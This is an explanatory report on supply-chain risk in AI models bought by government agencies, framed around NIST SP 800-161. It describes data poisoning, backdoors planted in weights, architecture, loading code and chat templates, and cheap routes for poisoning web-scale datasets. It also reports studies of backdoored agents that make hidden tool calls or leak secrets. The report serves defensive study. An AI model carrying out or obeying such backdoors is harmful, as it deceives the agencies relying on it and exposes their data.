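# Supply chain risk in AI models: poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and NIST SP 800-161

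## AI models as purchased components in government systems

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from instructions written by a programmer. Government agencies mostly buy or download models because a leading one is so expensive to develop from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. An agency that buys or downloads a model relies on people it doesn't know to write and select the training data, train the model and store the file. Any of them could tamper with the model or fail to notice that someone else had.

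*Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is the US government's main text on managing the cybersecurity risks that come with bought technology. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, published it as Special Publication (SP) 800-161. It explains how an organisation should identify, assess and respond to these risks, a practice NIST calls cybersecurity supply chain risk management (C-SCRM). The guidance responds to a 2021 executive order, and NIST (2024) issued corrections to it.

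### What training does

Most of today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of small calculating units that pass numbers along connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and together the weights determine the model's output for a given input. During training, an algorithm sets the weights using a very large collection of examples. It feeds the model one example at a time, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

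Developers of language models do this in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data: the algorithm runs through enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights until the model predicts well which word comes next. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand questions with good answers, or an agency's own past case files. In reinforcement learning there are scores instead of model answers. The model produces a reply, a person or an automatic check rates it, and the algorithm moves the weights towards replies that rate well. (NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, has the formal version, in which an agent interacts with an environment and learns the policy that maximises its reward.)

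Every training stage changes the model's weights, so anyone who can influence the examples or the scores can influence the model's behaviour. The finished file contains no record of which examples changed which weights.

A base model is a trained model that another developer adapts to a task. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not its developer publishes the training data. Some developers instead keep the weights on their own servers or a cloud provider's and sell access to the model.

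### Who supplies what

An agency that uses an AI model may well have a contract with only the last one or two parties in a long supply chain. The chain can start with the author of a web page. An organisation that copies the web in bulk collects the page, a dataset compiler filters the collection, and a model developer pretrains on the result. Contract workers write sample answers and rate the model's drafts. The developer then posts the weights on a public repository or offers the model as a hosted service. A software company may fine-tune the model for a task such as contract review and attach a search tool and a user interface. A cloud provider runs the resulting system, and the agency's staff then add their own documents.

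*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, lists six components of an AI supply chain: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Software means the frameworks and libraries around the model. Third-party services range from data hosting to managing an entire AI system. For infrastructure and hardware, the agency mostly advises continuing existing practice, because the risks are largely the same as those of conventional systems.

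The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a think-tank report, divides the data and model part of the chain into training data, testing data, models, architectures, weights and two kinds of software connection. It concludes that familiar measures such as access controls, monitoring and encryption would deal with many of the risks, but not with poisoned training data or backdoors in neural networks. That exception seems right, since encrypting a dataset does not remove poisoned data already in it.

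Model files can also carry ordinary malware that runs when someone loads the file. Safer file formats and scanners help against this malware, which is a separate problem from harmful behaviour that the model has learned.

### Data poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Suppose an agency buys a model that classifies network traffic as harmless or hostile, and an attacker has added examples to its training data in which hostile traffic with some unusual feature is labelled "harmless". The trained model catches ordinary attacks but lets through those with the feature. Deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves is called data poisoning. Hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition is met is a backdoor, and the input or condition that activates it, here the unusual feature, is the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall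 and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence community's multi-year TrojAI research programme, gives a very similar example and, like some other sources, uses the term "trojan" for a backdoor.

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored behaviour appears. If an attacker sends 100 hostile samples with the trigger to a backdoored filter and 95 pass, the rate is 95 per cent. This rate needs to be compared with the share of hostile samples the filter would miss without the backdoor. If that share is 2 per cent, about 2 of the 100 samples would have passed anyway, but if it is 60 per cent, about 60 would have. The agency's own acceptance test may not reveal the backdoor, because a backdoored filter can score as well as a clean one on 10,000 test samples if none of them contains the trigger.

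Data poisoning and backdoors overlap but are not the same. Poisoned data may make a model worse, or bias it on one subject, without creating a trigger. An attacker with access to the model can also insert a backdoor without poisoning any data, by directly changing the weights or even the architecture, as Reese and colleagues describe. Neither term covers prompt injection, which requires no tampering with the model. The attacker instead hides instructions in a document that the model later reads.

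### Three cases

For a buyer, tampering at each of three points in the supply chain needs separate treatment, because a safeguard that works at one point can be worthless at another.

In case (a), the developer published a sound model and somebody altered or replaced it later, on the repository, at a reseller or on the agency's own server. A clean original exists, so the agency can check its copy against the developer's checksum, a short value computed from the file that changes if the file does, or verify the developer's digital signature. Either check will expose the change unless the attacker has also replaced the checksum or stolen the signing key.

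**In case (b), an honest developer trained on poisoned data.** No clean original exists. The checksum matches and the signature is genuine because the backdoor was already in the weights when the developer signed them. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that, for datasets, such checks verify integrity against the source and miss any change made before publication. The developer is on the buyer's side and can open its data and training records to an investigation, but it does not know there is anything to look for.

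In case (c), the supplier planted the backdoor. The signature is again genuine, but the paperwork is also suspect because the supplier chose the data, ran the training and wrote up the test results, and could have made all of it look ordinary. The buyer needs evidence from someone other than the supplier.

NIST draws a related distinction between data poisoning, where the adversary controls part of the training data, and model poisoning, where the adversary controls the model and its parameters. This distinction matches these cases only loosely, since a dishonest supplier can also poison its own data. Some situations fit more than one case. A rogue employee at an honest company resembles (b) from the outside, but an insider with legitimate credentials may be able to reach the records as well as the data. An honest integrator can unknowingly resell a base model whose original supplier planted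 a backdoor. That is still case (c), because the classification depends on where the backdoor originated, not on who sold the model last.

### Why nobody can read a model as they read code

A buyer who distrusts ordinary software can, in principle, have someone read its source code. Source code specifies what the program does and under which conditions, so a reviewer can point to the passage that creates a backdoor. Even without the source code, specialists can reverse-engineer a compiled program to recover much of its logic.

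A model's weights contain no passage that states a learned rule such as "pass traffic with this feature." The rule may be spread across a great many parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and mixed up with everything else the model has learned. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 and that is tiny by present standards, had 1.5 billion parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as still poorly understood. Reese and colleagues remark that data is becoming a new way of writing code, but the buyer usually never sees that data, and nobody can yet turn the trained weights back into rules.

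Reviewers miss backdoors in conventional source code too, and many agencies run commercial software whose source they have never seen. Researchers can find some evidence of backdoors in a model's weights by looking for statistical oddities. These oddities are grounds for suspicion but don't show what the model will do, and Reese and colleagues report that the signal weakens in large, complex models.

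Testing shows only what a model does on the inputs somebody thought to try, and a language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all. NIST points out that, unlike some cryptographic algorithms, widely used machine learning algorithms have no formal proofs of security under stated conditions, so engineers adopt many defences because they appear to work.

How much of a model an agency can inspect depends on how it acquires the model. An agency that downloads an open-weight model can examine the weights, but often not the training data. An agency that pays for a hosted service typically can examine neither, and must rely on the model's outputs and the supplier's claims. TrojAI focused on inspecting finished models because buyers often have little or no view of the training data and process.

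### How far government already depends on such models

The largest American example is GenAI.mil, which the Department of Defense (the administration also calls it the Department of War) opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok on 31 August 2026. The work is mostly clerical and analytical. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) lists planning, policy, logistics and administration, and reports that the Navy had ordered its organisations to move to the platform by 30 April. According to the same article, Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat.

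Usage figures for GenAI.mil vary. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). A day later, the department's top AI officer gave the higher figure reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). Mazol's total was probably out of date, since *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) had already given 1.7 million at the start of July. Mazol also said the platform displaced "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere, and that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the present administration took office. The department now follows a "commercial-first"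 purchasing strategy, and Mazol said it would extend frontier models to its secret and top secret networks.

Commercial language models learn partly from public text written by strangers. The trade news site ExecutiveGov links GenAI.mil to this risk and cites a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. ChatGPT and Grok both hold accreditation at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon standard for cloud systems that handle sensitive unclassified information. The accreditation assesses the environment in which a model runs and doesn't cover what the model learned in pretraining. A former defense official told Defense One that models also go through security testing involving the National Security Agency before they reach GenAI.mil.

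None of this shows that anyone has compromised a government model. The TrojAI teams ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems, but the detectors have known weaknesses and could have missed one.

In early 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. The designation followed a dispute over contract terms and was unrelated to poisoned data or backdoors. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and certain lethal autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge held that the designation was "illegal and baseless", as Vincent reported.

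### Agents with files and tools

A backdoored chatbot produces bad text, which a person may read and reject. An agent is an AI system that opens files, runs commands and sends messages with limited human oversight. The same backdoor in an agent can cause an action, such as running unauthorised code, before anyone has reviewed it. For this reason, Reese and colleagues regard agent backdoors as both more potent and harder to detect. If an agent reads incoming mail or web pages, outsiders can also use these to deliver the trigger without breaking into the agency's network.

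An agent with access to data could do more damage. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom described a hypothetical system with access to maintenance schedules, equipment readiness data and deployment information. The system could combine these to assess which units are most vulnerable, even though no single document contains that assessment. Lee was talking about sensitive information in general, but a backdoor that made such a system leak would expose the assessment as well as the files.

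Defense personnel had built more than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by the summer of 2026. Army Cyber Command, which uses AI to defend and attack networks, still keeps a person in the loop for all of its agents' work, and an internal board decides which tasks an agent may eventually do alone. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that an agent could finish in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). If that figure is anywhere near right, having a person recheck every step would use up most of the time saved, and the board will face steady pressure to let agents work unsupervised.

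## How poisoned data gets into training sets

Anyone can publish on the open web, so an attacker needs no access to a developer's systems to bring about case (b), in which an honest developer trains on poisoned data. But a crawler, the program that gathers pages, has to find the poisoned page among billions of others, and the developer's filters have to let it through.

For years, most papers on poisoning, hundreds in all, assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset and studied how much damage would follow. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider could get poisoned data into the dataset at all. It describes two ways to do this without guessing which pages a crawler would visit.

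### Expired domains behind dataset links

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, for reasons of copyright, privacy and storage cost, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. The content at an address can change even though the list stays the same, so an attacker can replace an image after the publisher has compiled the list. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning because users who download the dataset later get a different image from the one the publisher saw.

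Expired domain names make the attack cheap. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and decide what every address under it returns. Expired domains hosted 0.71 per cent of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, and 1.51 per cent of those in COYO-700M. At 2023 prices, an attacker spending $60 a year could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of either dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. Older lists are more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought the domains behind 0.1 per cent of its images for less than $1,000.

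An old list is dangerous only if people still download from it. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, returned an error to every image request and logged who made it. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the total. A model trained on that copy misclassified the targeted image in 60 per cent of cases. In a second test, the attack aimed to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe, and it succeeded in more than 90 per cent of cases.

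Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out this attack. They looked for domains that had changed both owner and images, and found no attack. The one close match belonged to a domain speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. Six of the datasets they studied now come with hashes (checksums) of their images.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

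Developers train models on snapshots of Wikipedia, which Wikimedia publishes at regular intervals. If a malicious edit is live when a page is copied, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer later removes it from the site. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so an attacker's edit is most likely to be captured if it is made just before the copy. Carlini and colleagues call this tactic frontrunning poisoning.

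The snapshot process went through the articles in a fixed, documented order, so the researchers could estimate when it would reach most articles to within about half an hour. About 32 per cent of reverts took longer than an hour. From these two findings, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. Smaller Wikipedias tend to be easier targets because their snapshots finish sooner and vary less.

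The researchers estimated these figures from edit logs and made no edits themselves. They concede that rate limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below 6.5 per cent. But English Wikipedia has about seven million articles, so even a thousandth of that estimate would be more than 400 poisoned pages. Wikimedia could reduce the risk by copying articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot back for a day to include trusted moderators' corrections.

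### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published pretraining dataset. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether an attacker could reach this much larger part by posting comments on sites that belong to others. They multiplied three probabilities:

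P(inclusion) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Researchers scanned 181,857 archived pages and found comments on 3.4 per cent. They also put test comments into archived pages and ran the software that strips out menus and other clutter, which kept 71.9 per cent of the comments. Filtering removed much more. Rules on features such as length and repetition let through 28.8 per cent of the pages, a language check let through 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality check let through 47.1 per cent of the pages that passed both, or 5.5 per cent overall. Multiplying the three rates, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, gives about 0.13 per cent.

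At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the dataset has to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The 0.13 per cent covers all crawled pages, including the large majority that have no comments. Among pages with comments, the chance is about 4 per cent. Advertisements proved useless to an attacker because their text doesn't appear in the plain text that the pipeline extracts.

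The estimate could easily be too high for any particular model. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so they didn't measure how many comments spam protection would have stopped. They also tested only one set of filters, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

### Contractors, raters and other models

An attacker who infiltrates the contract workforce that writes fine-tuning examples doesn't need a web crawler to collect the poisoned text, and each example makes up a larger share of a much smaller dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that this route has been studied less than poisoning through the public web. They cite an earlier experiment in which as few as 100 poisoned examples made a language model treat arbitrary words as negative. Such experiments start with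 the poisoned examples already in the dataset, so they don't measure how many would get past a contractor's quality checks.

Poisoned data can also enter through human feedback. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict human raters' preferences and use its scores for reinforcement learning. If some raters consistently favour harmful replies when a trigger is present, the reward model can learn that preference and pass it on to the model being trained. Rando and Tramèr demonstrated such a backdoor in 2023.

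Developers also train on text that another model has written or rewritten. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned text, the planted gibberish and repeated instructions disappeared, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived. This is probably because a model asked to tidy up a page will drop nonsense but keep a fluent false sentence. A developer who uses another model's output also takes on the risks of that model's training data, which the developer may know nothing about.

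### The 250-document study

Researchers used to express the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor as a percentage of the training data. In a 2024 experiment, for example, the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. Larger models train on more data, so on this view an attacker would need more poisoned documents to backdoor a larger model. In October 2025, in the joint study mentioned earlier in connection with GenAI.mil, Souly and colleagues tested whether the same number of poisoned documents would still create a backdoor as the models and their datasets grew.

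The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, training three models with different random seeds at each number.

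The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. It would be of limited use to most attackers, but researchers can measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers only shows up once the model has learned to refuse them. The measure was perplexity, which captures how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens))

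Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Gibberish is close to unpredictable, so its perplexity is very high. The team had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

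The attack succeeded with 250 documents at every model size and amount of clean data tested, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100 documents. The team didn't test any number in between, so the threshold for this backdoor could be anywhere from 101 to 250.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. The last column below shows how many documents of that length an attacker would need to fill 0.1 per cent of the dataset.

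| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues suggest two offsetting effects to explain why the extra clean data doesn't weaken the poison. A larger model is trained on more clean text for each poisoned document, but it also learns more from each example.

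The researchers checked the result with a different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the data poisoned. The attack success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of their share of the data. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many into the same batch, the set of examples processed before each adjustment to the model's weights. They guess that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments towards the backdoor to learn it. On seven standard benchmarks, a backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one.

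### The fine-tuning runs

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They mixed the poisoned examples with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean ones, and the number of clean examples had little effect on the attack success rate. One model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 answered 96 per cent of harmful requests with the trigger and refused all of them without it. It refused 93 per cent when the trigger was slightly wrong.

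They repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service, this time with the language-switching backdoor. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the attack success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5 to 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1 per cent of the largest. In a curve fitted to the results, the required number grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, but the team warns that other curves would fit about as well.

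The number of poisoned examples needed did depend on other training choices. On the 1,000-example dataset, lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the weights, raised the number needed for 80 per cent success from 20 to 90. An attacker usually can't see or control the learning rate. For Llama, when all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, they mostly failed to leave a working backdoor.

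### How far the result reaches

Anthropic's own summary limits the 250-document finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The popular claim that 250 documents can backdoor any AI model goes well beyond the evidence. Souly and colleagues tested models only up to 13 billion parameters and did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a raw model into a product, although further clean training did weaken the language-switching backdoor. They also placed the poisoned documents in the dataset themselves. Some planted material, including gibberish, did not survive the rewriting test by Graf and colleagues.

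*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the most important objection for agents. Searching a system's memory and sending out what it finds is very different from producing gibberish, and the study doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to do it. This seems right, because producing gibberish takes no judgement about when or how to act, and a more complicated behaviour could well take more examples.

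*SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, in which poisoned examples taught an agent to make a hidden tool call, that is, to use a piece of software without being asked. A run counted as successful if the attack success rate reached 90 per cent. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 made up 49 per cent of the dataset, and success became common from about 1,000. As in the earlier study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset, but the number was at least ten times what GPT-3.5 Turbo had needed to switch languages. The models and training settings also differed, so the complexity of the behaviour can't account for the whole increase.

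*SilentCall* also found that the share of poisoned examples affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent tended to misbehave even without the trigger, which makes it easy to catch. Clean data helped the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

Larger models may need a smaller number of poisoned examples to learn a backdoor, not just a smaller share of the training data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters fine-tuned through adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. The larger model learned the backdoor from fewer examples and did slightly better on clean inputs. The evidence is thin because most poison levels had three runs and the higher ones had only one.

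*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that attack success rates rise steadily as models grow from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), appears to describe the same work and attributes it to researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic. According to the article, they poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, and agents built on the largest model produced the attacker's command in 92.7 per cent of triggered tests.

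The 92.7 per cent figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 generated answers contained the command, as 凤凰网 points out. If every answer had the same independent chance of containing it, a chance of about 8 per cent would be enough to produce that result. The experiment also does not show that a few hundred documents can plant such a command, since its poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent is about 600 times the share that 250 documents took up in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. It tested a larger and more realistic behaviour on a smaller model, and tests at the scale of commercial models are still missing.

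Percentages do matter for a different kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining data, with no backdoor in mind, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C and a are constants fitted to the data, and both change with model size and training time. An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general therefore has to corrupt more text as the dataset grows, but planting a hidden backdoor apparently doesn't require this. So a supplier's assurance that its model was trained on trillions of tokens is no evidence that a few hundred bad documents were harmless.

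### Propaganda seeded for chatbots to repeat

People also plant false or slanted text on the web so that chatbots will repeat it to anyone who asks. The pro-Russian Pravda network of websites is an example. This practice can be data poisoning, but it isn't a backdoor, because no hidden condition has to be met before the chatbot repeats the claim. A tester can find a planted claim by asking about its subject.

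Graf and colleagues planted text favouring one company over a rival in the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then checked which company each model rated as the more likely answer. With 0.1 per cent of the tokens poisoned, the largest model chose the favoured company 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning shrank this 19-point gap to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its bias after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent.

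Some false answers do not come from training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community with 46,000 followers that discusses feeding false stories to AI systems. It reports that such groups once got a false claim that President Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. A search summary can draw on pages retrieved when the user searches. If that happened here, the model's weights never changed, and removing the pages from the search results would have fixed the answer.

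## How a backdoor is built into a model

Training a good image classifier in 2017 could take weeks on many processors, so developers often paid a cloud service to do it or adapted a model someone else had published. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examined what a dishonest trainer could do, and much of the later research on backdoors built on it. In its scenario, the buyer specifies the network's layout, supplies the training data and accepts the finished model if it scores well enough on test images the trainer has never seen. A dishonest trainer therefore needs a model that passes this test but misbehaves when a trigger appears in an image.

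The researchers first tested the attack on handwritten digits, using a small mark in the corner of the image as the trigger. On clean digits, the backdoored models' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model without a backdoor. On digits with the trigger, they gave the attacker's chosen answer more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a traffic-sign detector to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it carried a particular sticker. Depending on the sticker, the detector misread 90 to 94 per cent of the stop signs with stickers. Its average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for a detector without a backdoor. It also misread a photograph of a real stop sign with a sticker near the researchers' office, with 95 per cent confidence.

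### One training run, two behaviours

The error that training tries to reduce is called the loss. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, write the loss for a backdoored model as a sum over a mixed dataset, which splits into two parts:

total loss = Σ loss(f(x), y) over clean examples + Σ loss(f(T(x)), y*) over poisoned examples

Here f is the model, x is an input, y is the correct answer, T(x) is the input with the trigger added, and y* is the answer the attacker wants. The clean part rises if the model gets ordinary inputs wrong, and the poisoned part rises if it fails to give y* when the trigger is present. Both parts can be low at once as long as the model can distinguish triggered inputs from the rest. An ordinary acceptance test contains only clean examples, so it measures only the clean part.

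Gu and colleagues compare the result to one network that does the job, another that looks for the trigger, and a switch that chooses between the correct answer and the attacker's. A trainer can't add the second network if the buyer has fixed the layout, but training can find weights that make a single network do all of this. In the traffic-sign detector, the researchers found three groups of neurons, the network's calculating units, that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

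In case (c), a dishonest supplier can adjust the training until both parts of the loss are low. In case (b), the attacker supplies only the poisoned examples, and the honest developer's training run minimises the loss on them along with the rest of the data.

A backdoor sometimes worsens a model's ordinary performance. In the digit experiments, a larger share of poisoned images made the backdoor more reliable but caused more errors on clean images. Wen and colleagues' backdoor lowered one model's score by less than a percentage point on a news-sorting task but by about 5.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A buyer would notice a loss of that size only by comparing the model with a version without the backdoor, which a dishonest supplier may never have made.

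### Where a backdoor can sit

An attacker can put a backdoor in at least five places, and each requires access to a different part of the supply chain.

| Location | Who must be dishonest or compromised | What a buyer could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, through poisoned data | A contributor of training data, or the developer | The training data, if the developer releases it |
| Weights, through direct edits | Anyone who can alter the finished file | The file's checksum, if an honest original exists |
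| Architecture | Whoever writes or alters the model's definition | The layers and the connections between them |
| Code shipped with the model | The code's author, or someone able to change it | The source code |
| Chat template | Anyone who repackages the model | The template, compared with the developer's own |

The last column applies only to a downloaded model.

Access to the training data would help a buyer look for poisoned examples, but finding none would not rule out a backdoor. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can plant a backdoor with clean data by controlling the order in which examples reach the model. This attack requires access to the training process, so posting pages on the web would not be enough.

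Editing a model's weights directly requires no training data. In a method that Hong and colleagues published in 2021, the attacker finds neurons in a trained model that can change without much harm to ordinary performance, and alters them to respond to a trigger. If this happens after the developer has published the model, a checksum will expose the change. If the supplier makes the edit before publication, the buyer has only the weights to examine, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some planted backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

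**Architecture.** A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections, which developers normally choose before training sets the weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) added a small trigger detector to an image classifier and connected it directly from the input to a late stage of the network. The detector has no trainable weights, so training does not change it. It stays inactive on ordinary images and sends large values into the later layers when the trigger appears.

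The researchers compared this architectural backdoor with backdoors made by poisoning the training data and by editing the weights by hand, using a set of small photographs in ten classes. An unmodified model scored 77.8 per cent on triggered images. The three backdoored models scored between 10 and 20 per cent, and random guessing would score 10. In a separate test, the researchers erased the weights of backdoored models and retrained the models to recognise faces. The backdoors in the weights disappeared, but the architectural backdoor still reduced the model's accuracy to the level of random guessing. A buyer who distrusts a supplier's weights and retrains the model therefore also needs to check the architecture.

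In this early design, the attacker could make the classifier wrong but couldn't choose which wrong answer it gave. The detector also needs a direct path from input to output, or the trainable layers can learn to cancel it out. An inspector can look for that path, though the irregular networks that automated design tools produce are harder to inspect by eye, a problem the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) also raises.

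Researchers have since extended the idea to language models. *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (2024) describes a version that needs no training. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025), the altered architecture copies data between requests that a server processes together, so one user's data could reach another user. This would be a serious problem for a service that several agencies share. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) studies how an attacker can tamper with a single reusable part, such as the text encoder of an image-and-text model, so that every service built on that part inherits the backdoor.

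Some models need more than standard software libraries to run, so their publishers supply Python files that define the model's calculations. The buyer's computer runs these files when it loads the model. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models, require such files. They also cite Siddiq and colleagues, who counted more than 45,000 repositories with such code on five platforms, none of which runs the code in isolation.

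Li and colleagues built an attack that targets buyers who fine-tune a model on their own premises to keep their data private. During fine-tuning, the supplied code searches the buyer's data for passwords, access keys and similar secrets and makes the model memorise them. The attacker later extracts them by querying the deployed model. In the default test, exact recovery succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time. Disconnecting the training computer from the internet doesn't prevent the attack, because the model itself contains the secrets. The attacker must be able to query the finished model, which is much harder if only agency staff can use it.

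A reviewer can read this code, but Li and colleagues report that their version evaded code auditing because it looked like an ordinary model definition.

**The chat template.** A chat model takes each conversation in a fixed layout, with markers that separate the user's words from the operator's instructions. A small program called the chat template produces this layout every time someone sends a message. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can add a backdoor by changing fewer than ten lines of this program, without changing the model's weights. The altered template checks the user's message for a trigger phrase and, if it finds one, inserts a hidden instruction that the model treats as coming from the operator.

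The study covered 18 models from seven families. With the trigger, average accuracy on factual questions fell from about 90 to 15 per cent, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. Without it, accuracy barely changed. In another test, the models included a web link of the attacker's choice in about 90 per cent of triggered answers. Models that were better at following instructions tended to be more vulnerable. The attack depends on the model following instructions, but the study doesn't establish that being better at this makes a model more vulnerable.

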